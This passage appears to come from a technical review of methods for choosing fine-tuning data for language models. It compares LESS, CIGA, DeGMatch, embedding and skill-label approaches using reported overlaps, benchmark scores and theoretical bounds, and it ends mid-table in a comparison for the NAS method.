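If a similarity score measures the target skill, rewording the instructions in the query set should matter little. In October 2026, Gu and colleagues tested this by writing five versions of the queries for each of five benchmarks. For GSM8K, one version begins "Solve the following math problem" and another "Work through the problem and give the answer". The problems and answers stayed the same. For each version, they selected 5% of a pool of about 330,000 examples.

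They measured the overlap between two subsets as the number of examples in both, divided by the number in either. LESS had an average overlap of 48% when using Llama 2 7B and 40% when using Qwen3-4B-Base, which means that two subsets shared about 65% and 57% of their examples, respectively. Random subsets of this size would have an overlap of under 3%, so the selections weren't arbitrary. Still, a change of phrasing typically replaced more than a third of the training set.

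The results differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. CIGA, in the table below, is the fix that Gu and colleagues propose. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Overlap (%) | LESS, Llama 2 | CIGA, Llama 2 | LESS, Qwen3 | CIGA, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4 | 42.4 | 62.8 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | 62.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 68.1 |
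| BBH | 68.9 | 71.9 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K | 46.1 | 52.0 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| HellaSwag | 22.6 | 49.3 | 18.5 | 36.6 |
| Average | 48.2 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 48.7 |

Some of the rewordings also remove information about the task. One version of the BBH queries replaces the puzzle description with "Answer the question below", and one MMLU version leaves out the subject. A selection method might reasonably select different examples without that information. However, the overlaps were lowest on GSM8K and HellaSwag, where the versions differ only in a generic instruction and a label or two.

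It's also unclear how much the instability matters. Two subsets with few examples in common could train equally good models, and Gu and colleagues don't report how accuracy varied across the five versions. With Qwen3, every selection method they tried scored between 77.0 and 79.3 on GSM8K, so the choice of examples made little difference there.

### How CIGA works

CIGA (Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution) starts from the idea that some layers of a model respond more to phrasing than others. For each layer $l$, it measures the average size of the gradient-based update, $\mu_l$, and how much the update varies between rewordings of the same query, $\sigma_l$. It puts both on a common scale by subtracting the mean over all layers and dividing by the standard deviation, then picks the layer with the highest value of

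$$S_l = \hat{\mu}_l - 0.7\,\hat{\sigma}_l$$

Suppose a middle layer has $\hat{\mu} = 1.0$ and $\hat{\sigma} = 0.2$, and a late layer has $\hat{\mu} = 1.5$ and $\hat{\sigma} = 1.4$. The late layer has larger updates, but its score is 0.52 and the middle layer's is 0.86, so CIGA uses the middle layer. In the experiments, it always chose a layer near the middle, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama 2 and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3.

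The method then ranks the pool twice, by gradient similarity in that layer and by the similarity of sentence embeddings, and combines the two ranks:

$$\text{CIGA}(z) = \frac{1-\beta}{60 + R_{\text{grad}}(z)} + \frac{\beta}{60 + R_{\text{sem}}(z)}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, a candidate ranked first by gradient and 100th by embedding scores 0.0134, which is lower than the 0.0143 for a candidate ranked tenth on both lists. CIGA sets $\beta$ separately for each target. It gives the embeddings less weight if the gradients of different queries remain easy to tell apart despite the rewording. It also does this if the best embedding matches are very close to the target, because relying on them would then make the subset too narrow.

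Average overlap rose by ten points with Llama 2 and nearly nine with Qwen3. Using the chosen layer without embeddings already gave 56.4% with Llama 2 and 47.0% with Qwen3, so most of the gain came from the choice of layer. However, CIGA was less stable than LESS on TyDiQA with Qwen3.

The trained models also improved, but by less. Across the five benchmarks, CIGA beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points with Llama 2 and 1.0 with Qwen3, while LESS beat random selection by 0.7 and 0.6. CIGA's advantage over LESS was statistically significant only with Llama 2. Gu and colleagues chose the method's two main constants using results on TyDiQA, the benchmark where CIGA gained the most over random selection. Changing the 0.7 in the formula to 0.4 lowered the TyDiQA score from 56.2 to 54.3, slightly below the 54.7 for LESS. The comparison may also be unfair to LESS. Gu and colleagues report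 using four checkpoints for LESS in one part of the paper but only one in another, and LESS loses much of its advantage with only one.

CIGA also takes less processor time than LESS with four checkpoints (21 hours against 74) because it needs only one checkpoint and one layer.

A more basic limitation is that all five versions of a query have the same answer. A layer's gradients can be stable under these rewordings and still depend strongly on the answer's format, which Kim and colleagues found to dominate. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the query was a BBH question about a Boolean expression, and LESS and CIGA both chose responses to the same puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. LESS chose a long conversation in which the assistant corrects an earlier mistake, and CIGA chose a single reply in numbered steps. CIGA's choice looks like a better match mainly because of how it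 lays out the answer.

### When every answer has the same format

Answer format varies little in a pool of long reasoning solutions. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a pool of 93,000 mathematics problems, each followed by a solution from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each target exam, they narrowed the pool to problems with similar embeddings, then found the directions in which the gradients of the remaining examples varied most. Fifty directions accounted for 87 to 89% of the variation, and the same directions dominated for every target exam.

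The table shows how strongly the two largest directions were related to properties of the solutions, as rank correlations without their signs.

| Property | Largest direction | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Length of the solution | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Whether it is an algebra problem | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whether it is a geometry problem | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Gradient similarity in this pool therefore mostly reflects length and related properties, and the type of problem has little effect. But the gradients do contain information about the target. Lee and colleagues could tell which of five exams a ranking was for 56% of the time using only the fifty dominant directions, and 71% of the time with those directions removed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All five were mathematics exams, which made them harder to tell apart than exams in different subjects.

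DeGMatch removes the dominant directions before comparing gradients. Suppose the first coordinate of a gradient reflects length and the second reflects the type of problem:

| | Gradient | Similarity to target | After removing the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (6, 1) | – | – |
| Candidate 1 | (6, −1) | 0.95 | −1 |
| Candidate 2 | (−2, 1) | −0.81 | 1 |

An ordinary comparison scores Candidate 1 much higher because it has the right length, even though it is the wrong type of problem. Removing the first coordinate reverses the ranking.

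In practice, removing the mean and the dominant directions from the gradients had a small effect. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 selected solutions and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Selecting by the direction of the original gradients gave an average score of 44.9, and selecting after the removal gave 45.9. The gain could be noise, because the error from sampling the model's answers was about a point on each test and the researchers did only one training run per subset.

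The complete method, which also gives more weight to large gradients, did better. With 10,000 solutions it averaged 60.7 on eight tests, compared with 57.0 for LESS and 55.0 for random selection. Choosing the longest solutions gave 58.7. Long solutions tend to go with harder problems, so a score that ignored length completely might lose useful information.

### Evidence from pretraining and from embeddings

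Another way to test a similarity score is to check whether it finds training examples known to have taught a model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2 models trained from scratch. For each of four grammatical patterns, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), they trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences containing the pattern. They kept the test sentences that only the first model got right, then checked whether the removed sentences were among the ten highest-scoring training examples.

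The scores were related to the right property on average, but results varied widely. At best, 86% of the top ten examples contained the pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns. BM25 found reflexives every time. Many of the examples without the pattern were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Plain gradient similarity, the method closest to LESS, was the weakest of the three gradient methods. The other two also correct for how the training loss curves around the final parameters.

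Facts were harder to trace than grammar. For a fact that links two names, such as Paris and France, only 19% of the top examples mentioned both names and 66% mentioned just one. Overlapping with these groups, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. LESS does the same scaling when it uses cosine similarity. However, Sindlinger and colleagues studied small models in pretraining, and fine-tuning examples may behave differently.

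Comparing texts by their embeddings, as RDS and RDS+ do, doesn't avoid the problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, instruction-tuned models and dedicated embedding models to see whether a sentence's vector is closer to a paraphrase or to a distractor that shares its words but means something else. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the vector was often closer to the distractor. The paper attributes this to pretraining, where words such as names are efficient clues to what comes next. Embeddings therefore probably share some of the weakness of word counts, which put the muffin advert closer to the muffin problem than the water tank problem was.

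### Is matching the format a fault?

A developer who wants a higher MMLU score may not care why a selection method works. Kim and colleagues do not dispute the measured gains from LESS, and they grant that the right format often raises scores. They disagree with Xia and colleagues about why LESS works. Format is also part of many real tasks. If a program needs answers in JSON, examples of valid JSON are relevant training data whatever their subject.

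Similarity scores can mislead when the query set has a format that the eventual use doesn't. Suppose a hospital wants a model that explains drug interactions to nurses, but its only examples are multiple-choice exam questions. A similarity score based mainly on format would select examples with short answers on any subject. Training on them might raise the model's exam score by teaching it to reply reliably with one letter, while its explanations get shorter and no more accurate, leaving it no more useful to nurses and perhaps less.

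The gain should also shrink when a model can already produce the format. Newer base models have often seen many exam questions and worked solutions in pretraining, so they have less to learn from examples of the format. This might be one reason LESS had a clear lead over random selection with Llama 2 and a much smaller one with some later models, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The pool of candidate examples can cause the same failure. In most public collections, reasoning problems come with worked steps and factual questions come with short answers, so selecting examples by format finds roughly the right skill. In a company's records, the arithmetic might be in terse spreadsheet notes and the step-by-step text in instructions for resetting a password. A search that started from GSM8K's worked solutions could then return mostly password instructions.

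### The missing experiment

Neither of the two main studies establishes how this affects a trained model. Kim and colleagues measured gradients and counted formats but did not train a model on the results. Gu and colleagues did retrain, but on an ordinary pool of examples, where format and task are correlated. The remaining test is to retrain a model on a pool that separates the two.

A small version would need four equal groups of examples: arithmetic questions with lettered options, arithmetic questions with written-out answers, and the same two formats for history questions. The queries would be arithmetic questions with lettered options. The experimenter would remove the group that matches the queries in both skill and format, then have each method choose from the other three. A method that matches examples by skill should choose arithmetic with written-out answers, and one that matches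 by format should choose history with lettered options.

The experimenter would then train a model on each selection and on a random selection of the same size, and test each model's arithmetic with and without options. If the history examples raised the score only on the test with options, the gain would come from the format. If the arithmetic examples raised both scores, a selection method that overlooked them would have missed data that teaches the skill. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would show whether training on the format still helps.

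Kim and colleagues suggest a related study in which every answer in the pool has the same format. It would test whether selection then follows the content more closely, and whether fine-tuning improves as a result. Developers could also use this approach directly, by having a language model rewrite the answers into a common format before selection. They could still train on the original versions.

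## Does closeness to the target predict performance after training?

Developers need similarity scores that predict how well a model will perform after training on the selected examples. This depends on three conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold. Training on examples close to the queries must lower the query loss more than training on distant examples does. The lower loss must lead to more correct answers on the benchmark, and the higher benchmark score must reflect a gain in the target capability.

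Nayak and colleagues tested how score relates to loss and how loss relates to accuracy. They kept the selection rule fixed and changed the vectors representing the examples, so any difference in the results came from the vectors. Du, Song and colleagues had separated representation from selection in a similar way in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, and found that vectors built from training gradients generally led to better selections.

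### From the nearest tenth of the pool to the farthest

The main experiment used a pool of about 198,000 pairs from Tülu 2 and five target tasks: BBH, HumanEval, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. For each task, Nayak and colleagues ranked the whole pool with the round-robin rule, starting with the candidates nearest to the queries, and split the ranking into ten equal bands. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on the first 500 examples from each band, so one model trained on candidates 1 to 500, the next on roughly 19,800 to 20,300, and so on. They did this with the gradient vectors from LESS, the averaged hidden states from RDS+, and sentence embeddings from GTR-base.

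With LESS, the query loss rose strongly with distance, and the nearest band gave the lowest loss on every task. With the other two representations, RDS+ and embeddings, distance had little relation to loss. The farthest band sometimes had the lowest loss, as with RDS+ on BBH and embeddings on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four models. The rank correlation between distance band and query loss averaged 0.89 for LESS, 0.71 for their output-layer gradients, which take less compute, and 0.06 for RDS+. With ten bands, a single correlation above about 0.65 is unlikely to arise by chance, so an average of 0.89 over 20 combinations of model and task is strong evidence that distance under LESS predicts query loss.

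LESS has an advantage in this test, though. As Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024) explains, the method selects data to minimise the loss on the few target examples, and the test measures the loss on those same examples. A low loss on GSM8K's eight target examples doesn't guarantee a low loss on its 1,319 test problems. *Train on Validation (ToV)* avoids this problem by measuring the loss on separate test examples.

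Gradient scores also seem to work mainly at the start of training. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on 5,000 selected examples for 80 steps, the median LESS run had reached 82% of its largest drop in query loss by step ten, compared with 35% for random data. This makes sense because the scores estimate the effect of a small step from a model that has had little or no fine-tuning.

Another weakness of the estimate is that LESS uses Adam's running averages, which treat each parameter as independent of the others. *GIST*, another method for targeted selection, is based on the finding that this assumption does not hold with LoRA, which LESS uses for its warm-up. The scores are evidently still good enough to rank broad bands of the pool.

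### Lower loss without higher accuracy

Benchmark scores also tended to fall as LESS distance increased on four of the five tasks. But within the nearest band, models trained on embedding selections outscored those trained on LESS selections on four of the five tasks, despite having a much higher query loss.

This reversal may be partly noise. The first 500 examples in the nearest band should be the ones round-robin selects with a budget of 500. Nayak and colleagues also tested budgets from 500 to 10,000, averaging three training runs per setting. In those tests, LESS did best overall on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro.

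Those budget tests give firmer evidence that loss and accuracy can diverge. LESS had the lowest query loss on every task at every budget, but not always the best benchmark score. The table shows the Llama 2 7B scores on two of the tasks.

| Task and budget | LESS | RDS+ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 1,000 examples | 25.0 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| HumanEval, 5,000 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval, 10,000 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
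| GSM8K, 1,000 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 15.0 |
| GSM8K, 5,000 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 16.7 |
| GSM8K, 10,000 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 17.3 |

On HumanEval, LESS came last at all three budgets. With 10,000 examples, it scored four points lower than random selection, a difference of about six of the 148 test problems. The test gives the model ten attempts at each problem and accepts any working program, whereas the query loss measures how closely the model predicts one particular solution. A model could therefore get worse at predicting that solution even as it gets better at writing working code.

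Averaging over tokens creates a similar gap in mathematics. Suppose a worked solution has 49 tokens of wording and one token for the final number:

| | Probability of each wording token | Probability of the correct number | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

Model A has the lower loss, but model B is twice as likely to give the right answer. A selection method that minimises query loss would select the data that produced model A.

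Loss can predict performance well in other settings. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) measured the loss of code models on validation examples at 20 checkpoints and found that it closely followed their performance on programming tasks. But successive checkpoints tend to improve in many ways at once, while models trained on different subsets are harder to compare by loss because one subset may mostly teach the wording and another the calculation.

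Nayak and colleagues then divided the nearest band into ten smaller ones and trained on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the query loss still rose with distance, but the benchmark scores hardly differed. This matters in practice because even selecting 10,000 examples uses only about the nearest 5% of the pool, which is half of the original nearest band.

Sequence length might explain some of the differences between representations. For every task, LESS selected shorter examples than RDS+ and embeddings did, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped those two methods at larger budgets.

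### How the lead over random changes with the budget

Random sampling tends to catch up with targeted selection as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues published scores that can be used to check this for LESS on four models. The table shows LESS's lead over random selection in points, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | 1,000 examples | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
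| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, without GSM8K | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The lead shrinks clearly with both Llama models. With Qwen3 it is small throughout and shows no trend. OLMo's lead of 9.3 comes from GSM8K, where models trained on 5,000 random examples averaged 28.7, with a standard deviation of 12.1 between runs. With 1,000 and 10,000 random examples, they averaged 61.5 and 70.0. Without GSM8K, OLMo's lead is small and shrinks.

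Much of the advantage comes from TyDiQA, which accounts for over half of the average lead at every budget with Llama 3.2 3B. Differences on single tasks also call for some caution, because some of the random baseline's scores changed by as much as three points when Zhang and colleagues drew new random subsets for Llama 3.2 3B.

The lead over random sampling can shrink as the budget grows because selection has to include more distant candidates, while a larger random sample from a good pool contains more useful examples. Nayak and colleagues attribute the strength of random sampling to the careful curation of their pools. Adding more selected examples sometimes raised the query loss, which fits the early burst of improvement that Zhang and colleagues observed.

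### Newer models and another pool

Nayak and colleagues repeated their tests with Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B Base and OLMo 3 7B. LESS distance still predicted query loss for all four, but it was less closely related to accuracy for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, especially on BBH and HumanEval. Both models saw a lot of pretraining text for their size, so they may have had less to learn from the pool. Where fine-tuning improved a model, LESS often did best.

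Changing the pool made more difference. Nayak and colleagues drew 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more data for mathematics, coding, following precise instructions and several languages. They left out examples that involve software tools. LESS distance again predicted query loss, but RDS+ and embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K. LESS did consistently better across models only on TyDiQA.

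The paper's main text calls the link between distance and accuracy in this pool less consistent, while an appendix says it was often strong, and stronger for LESS than for the other representations. Both descriptions could be true if bands far from the target gave poor results while the nearest candidates from different methods gave similar ones. In a plain-language summary, Nayak and colleagues write that closeness in gradients "consistently lines up with better fine-tuning results". Their experiments support that claim for query loss, but the results for accuracy depended on the model and the pool.

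The model that supplies the gradients also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. At larger budgets, gradients from smaller models selected better data for Llama 2 7B than its own gradients did on three of the five tasks. We would not expect this if LESS accurately estimated how examples would affect Llama 2 7B. Data selected with gradients from SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, matched or beat randomly selected data on every task, while data selected with Pythia 160M, a model of about the same size, often did no better than random. Nayak and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a model's gradients selected data and the amount of text it was pretrained on either.

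Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, compared whole datasets and also found that their effects depended on the model. They produced 1,070 models by fine-tuning 12 base models on ten datasets in various settings. Some patterns held widely, such as mathematics data helping with mathematics. But two datasets that had similar effects on one model could have unrelated or opposite effects on another.

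A dataset's low perplexity under the base model predicted benchmark gains better than its embedding similarity to the benchmark did. Embeddings also gave weak results in the distance test. The perplexity result counts against choosing high-perplexity examples for their difficulty. Answer style may explain part of this result, because short answers tend to have high perplexity and the short-answer FLAN data lowered most scores.

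### A bound on the target loss

Nayak and colleagues give two theorems to explain when selecting by distance should work. One is the bound on the test loss that came up earlier with the selection rules. They derive it by applying a known result about moving from one dataset to another twice, first from the queries to the test and then from the selected subset to the queries:

$$L_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) \le L_{\mathcal{Q}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) + W(\mathcal{Q}, \mathcal{E}) + \dots$$

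$$L_{\mathcal{Q}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) \le L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) + W(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{Q}) + \dots$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the test set $\mathcal{E}$, the query set $\mathcal{Q}$ or the selected subset $\mathcal{S}$, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two sets. The dots stand for joint-error and sampling terms. Combining the two lines gives the full bound, with the joint-error terms collected into $\lambda$. The training error $L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}})$ also depends on the selected subset, so choosing a subset closer to the queries doesn't necessarily lower the bound.

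The joint-error term $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $L_{\mathcal{S}} + 2L_{\mathcal{Q}} + L_{\mathcal{E}}$ that training on any subset of size $B$ from the pool can achieve. Suppose the target is arithmetic, and the best subset gives losses of 0.1 on the selected examples, 0.2 on the queries and 0.2 on the test. Then $\lambda$ is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the pool contains no arithmetic and the best subset gives losses of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, $\lambda$ is 2.5. No matching rule can lower $\lambda$, because it is already the minimum over all subsets of size $B$.

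The bound is also too loose to be informative with so few queries. With $M$ queries, the sampling error is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{E}|}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{c}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}, \qquad c < \sqrt{2}$$

For TyDiQA's nine queries and 5,077 test examples, with a budget of 500 and a bound that holds with 80% probability ($\delta = 0.1$), this term is at least 1.3. If the loss can only range from 0 to 1, this term alone puts the bound above the maximum loss. The proof also requires a convex, bounded loss that obeys the triangle inequality, but the log loss used to train language models has no upper limit.

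### A bound on the gain over random sampling

The other theorem limits how much selection can gain over random sampling. Let $\mathcal{S}_W$ be the subset of size $B$ closest to the queries, and $\mathcal{R}$ a random sample of the same size, drawn with replacement. Then, with high probability,

$$L_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_{\mathcal{R}}) - L_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}_W}) \le C\,\big(a_B + b_B + W(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{Q}) + W(\mathcal{S}_W, \mathcal{Q})\big)$$

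$$\text{where } a_B = \frac{C_d\,\Delta}{B^{1/d}} \quad \text{and} \quad b_B = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2B}}\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

The left side of the inequality is the reduction in test loss from selecting by distance. On the right, $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance between two candidates, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants. The proof assumes that training on similar datasets gives similar losses. It then compares, in turn, the random sample with the pool $\mathcal{D}$, the pool with the queries, and the queries with the selected subset. A larger random sample resembles the pool more closely, so $a_B$ and $b_B$ shrink as the budget grows.

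The other two terms do not shrink in this way. The distance from the pool to the queries is fixed, and the distance from the selected subset to the queries will usually grow as close matches run out. If the budget were the entire pool, selecting and sampling without replacement would give the same data, so the gain would be zero, but these two terms would still add up to $2W(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{Q})$.

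Even the leading term, $a_B$, barely changes when the vectors have many dimensions. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so increasing the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces $B^{-1/d}$ by about 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues point out that the data may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. With ten dimensions, the same increase would reduce the term by 26%. The theorem is therefore compatible with a shrinking lead, but it doesn't explain why the lead shrinks as fast as it does with the Llama models.

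In a test of the prediction on MMLU-Pro, the difference in loss between LESS and random selection shrank as the budget grew. With three of the selection rules, the difference from random selection shrank no faster than the nearly flat $B^{-1/d}$ curve up to 2,500 examples. An upper limit on the gain can't show that selection helps, since a gain of zero would also satisfy it.

This theorem assumes strong convexity, which means that the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters with a single lowest point. Training on a given dataset then always leads to that point, and a small change in the data moves it only a little. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape, and two epochs of fine-tuning may not reach a lowest point.

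### From benchmark accuracy to capability

A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean the model has learned the target skill. MMLU-Pro was one of three tasks on which LESS had a clear lead in Nayak and colleagues' budget tests. Zhang and colleagues found that, under the same zero-shot evaluation, many fine-tuned models didn't answer in the expected format, so the scores depended mainly on format. When they retrained the models and tested them with five worked examples in the prompt, all four methods, including random selection, scored within 1.3 points of one another on every model at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000. LESS's original lead probably came more from differences in answer format than from differences in knowledge.

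Leakage of benchmark test sets into training data can also distort the scores. Nayak and colleagues suggested it as one reason why Qwen3 without fine-tuning beat the fine-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such leakage in the training data of base models. A model already trained on the test questions may lose points after fine-tuning on data that would teach another model something useful.

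Testing on a related benchmark can help separate a broad gain from a narrow one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tunes OLMo 3 Instruct on copies or paraphrases of half a benchmark's questions, then tests it on the other half and on a related benchmark. If the gain on the unseen half doesn't extend to the related benchmark, the paper calls it shallow generalisation. A suitable related benchmark is difficult to find. One of those used was so hard that the model scored close to chance, and another tested science while the original tested logic puzzles.

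Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another that supposedly tests the same ability. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that data mixtures which improve one benchmark often lower scores on others in the same category, such as commonsense reasoning. Studies of targeted selection usually take the queries and the test from the same benchmark, so they wouldn't detect this.

The data that gives the best score after fine-tuning may not give the best score after later training either. Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers to problems. In one comparison in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), varied data without repeats gave scores 5% lower than repeated data after fine-tuning, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning.

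## Selecting by skill labels, internal activations and trial training runs

A developer who wants to teach a skill could look for examples that use it, rather than assume that examples with similar text or gradients will. Some methods have a language model name the skills each example needs, and others compare examples by how a model's neurons respond to them. A third group measures or estimates how training on different data changes a model's results.

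### A tree of skills

Skill labels would match the muffin problem with the water tank problem and leave out the advert. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to choose 1,000 examples from 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

The labeling method starts from an existing tree of mathematical skills, with broad areas at the top and narrow skills at the bottom. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reads a problem and its solution, picks the broad areas involved, and then picks from each area's subdivisions, level by level, until it reaches the bottom. Each path down the tree gives a chain of labels, such as Mathematics → Probability → Bayes' theorem, and a problem can have several.

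The student model (the one they will fine-tune) then attempts the problems, which gives an accuracy $a_k$ for each bottom-level skill $k$. The method draws skills with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{\min(1/a_k,\ 10{,}000)}{\sum_j \min(1/a_j,\ 10{,}000)}$$

Three skills with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30% have probabilities of 18%, 27% and 55%. The cap of 10,000 prevents division by zero, but it is so high that a rare skill with only one problem, which the student got wrong, would have as much weight as 5,000 skills with 50% accuracy combined.

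Low accuracy on a skill can also be caused by a different missing skill. If a student model fails a problem labeled with both addition and Bayes' theorem because it can't apply Bayes' theorem, its accuracy on addition problems falls too. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) instead has GPT-4o-mini read the student's answers to difficult questions and name the missing skills. The method then draws more training questions that need those skills.

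Zhang and colleagues report average gains over random selection of 1.6 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.4 with Qwen3-8B across five sets of competition problems. These gains combine the effects of the selection method and of writing the chain of skills before each selected solution. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Training data (1,000 examples) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
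|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 66.7 | 48.8 |
| Random | 66.8 | 68.1 | 52.0 |
| Chosen by skill | 67.3 | 68.5 | 52.3 |
| Random, with skill chains | 67.6 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Chosen by skill, with skill chains | 68.4 | 69.5 | 53.0 |

Selection alone added 0.3 to 0.5 points. With each Qwen model, that gain came from one small test: AIME 2024 (30 problems) for the 4B model and AMC23 (40 problems) for the 8B model. The other four tests together showed no gain. Zhang and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem but don't report repeated training runs, so the effect of selection could be noise.

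They also used 500 problems from the MATH benchmark to check whether the gains were in the skills they had emphasised. Weak skills, which the method samples more often, improved more, and strong skills stayed strong. Accuracy was also more even across skills than after random selection. This supports the method, but weak skills also have more room to improve, and a skill that scored low on a few test problems partly through bad luck will tend to score higher the next time.

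The method still depends on the labeller's taxonomy. The researchers read about 100 labelled examples and found no mistakes, but a correct label may not match anything the student learns as a unit. When they replaced the skill tree with another, EvalTree, Qwen3-4B's score for selection without skill chains rose from 67.3 to 68.2, a larger difference than the original gain over random selection.

Labelling the pool took about 200 GPU hours, compared with 40 for each training run on 1,000 examples. The labels can be reused for any number of students, but the reported hours don't include the student's own attempts at the 100,000 problems, which a developer would have to repeat for every new student.

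### Concepts or skills

Performance on a benchmark may depend more on familiarity with its subject matter than on practice at a skill. Bai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts or Skills?*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They gave each example a concept vector, which is an embedding of the image alone, and a skill vector. For the skill vector, they had GPT-4o list the visual skills needed to answer the question, such as counting or reading text, and encoded the list with a sentence-embedding model.

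For each of 12 benchmarks, the researchers selected the training examples nearest to it by concept or by skill, from a pool of 665,000. They then trained a model with 7 billion language parameters on each selection. These are the results for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Random, 5% of pool | Concept, 5% | Skill, 5% | Random, 10% | Concept, 10% | Skill, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
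| ScienceQA (science questions) | 65.9 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 50.8 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 51.9 | 54.2 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 45.2 | 43.2 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 72.2 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| VizWiz (photos by blind people) | 28.4 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 30.8 |

Matching skills clearly helped with science questions and diagrams at both budgets. But five of the 12 benchmarks, including VizWiz, moved from one group to the other between the two budgets, so the division into two kinds of benchmark is less stable than Bai and colleagues suggest. Combining the two scores didn't consistently beat using the better one alone.

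Concept matching and skill matching also use different inputs. The concept vector doesn't use the question, while GPT-4o gets both the question and the answer when it lists the skills. Some of the advantage of skill matching could therefore come from finding similar kinds of questions, including ones with a similar answer format.

### Comparing neuron activity

Skill labels require skills that people or language models can put into words. Activation methods rely instead on the assumption that examples needing the same skill produce similar activity inside a model. NAS, the method in *Neuronal Activation States as Sample Embeddings for Data Selection* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025), starts with the hidden states in the second-to-last layer of Llama 3 8B. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so NAS uses a sparse autoencoder to split the states into many more features.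 It keeps the 192 strongest features for each token and averages them over the text.

NAS also averages the vectors of the target examples into one vector, $t$. It scores a candidate with vector $c$ by

$$J(c, t) = \frac{\sum_k \min(c_k, t_k)}{\sum_k \max(c_k, t_k)}$$

Suppose the target has the features (0.4, 0.2, 0) and a candidate has (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The smaller values for each feature add up to 0.4 and the larger ones to 0.8, so the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The candidate loses points for having too little of the first feature and for having a third one that the target lacks.

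Ma and colleagues selected 5% of each of two pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and the four-dataset pool from the LESS experiments. The scores are averages over five benchmarks for OpenHermes and three for the LESS pool.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Llama 3.1 8B | LESS pool, Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes, OLMo 7B | LESS pool, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 66.5 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| Random | 52.7 | 66.1 | 26.3 | 30.5 |
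| BM25 | 54.5 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
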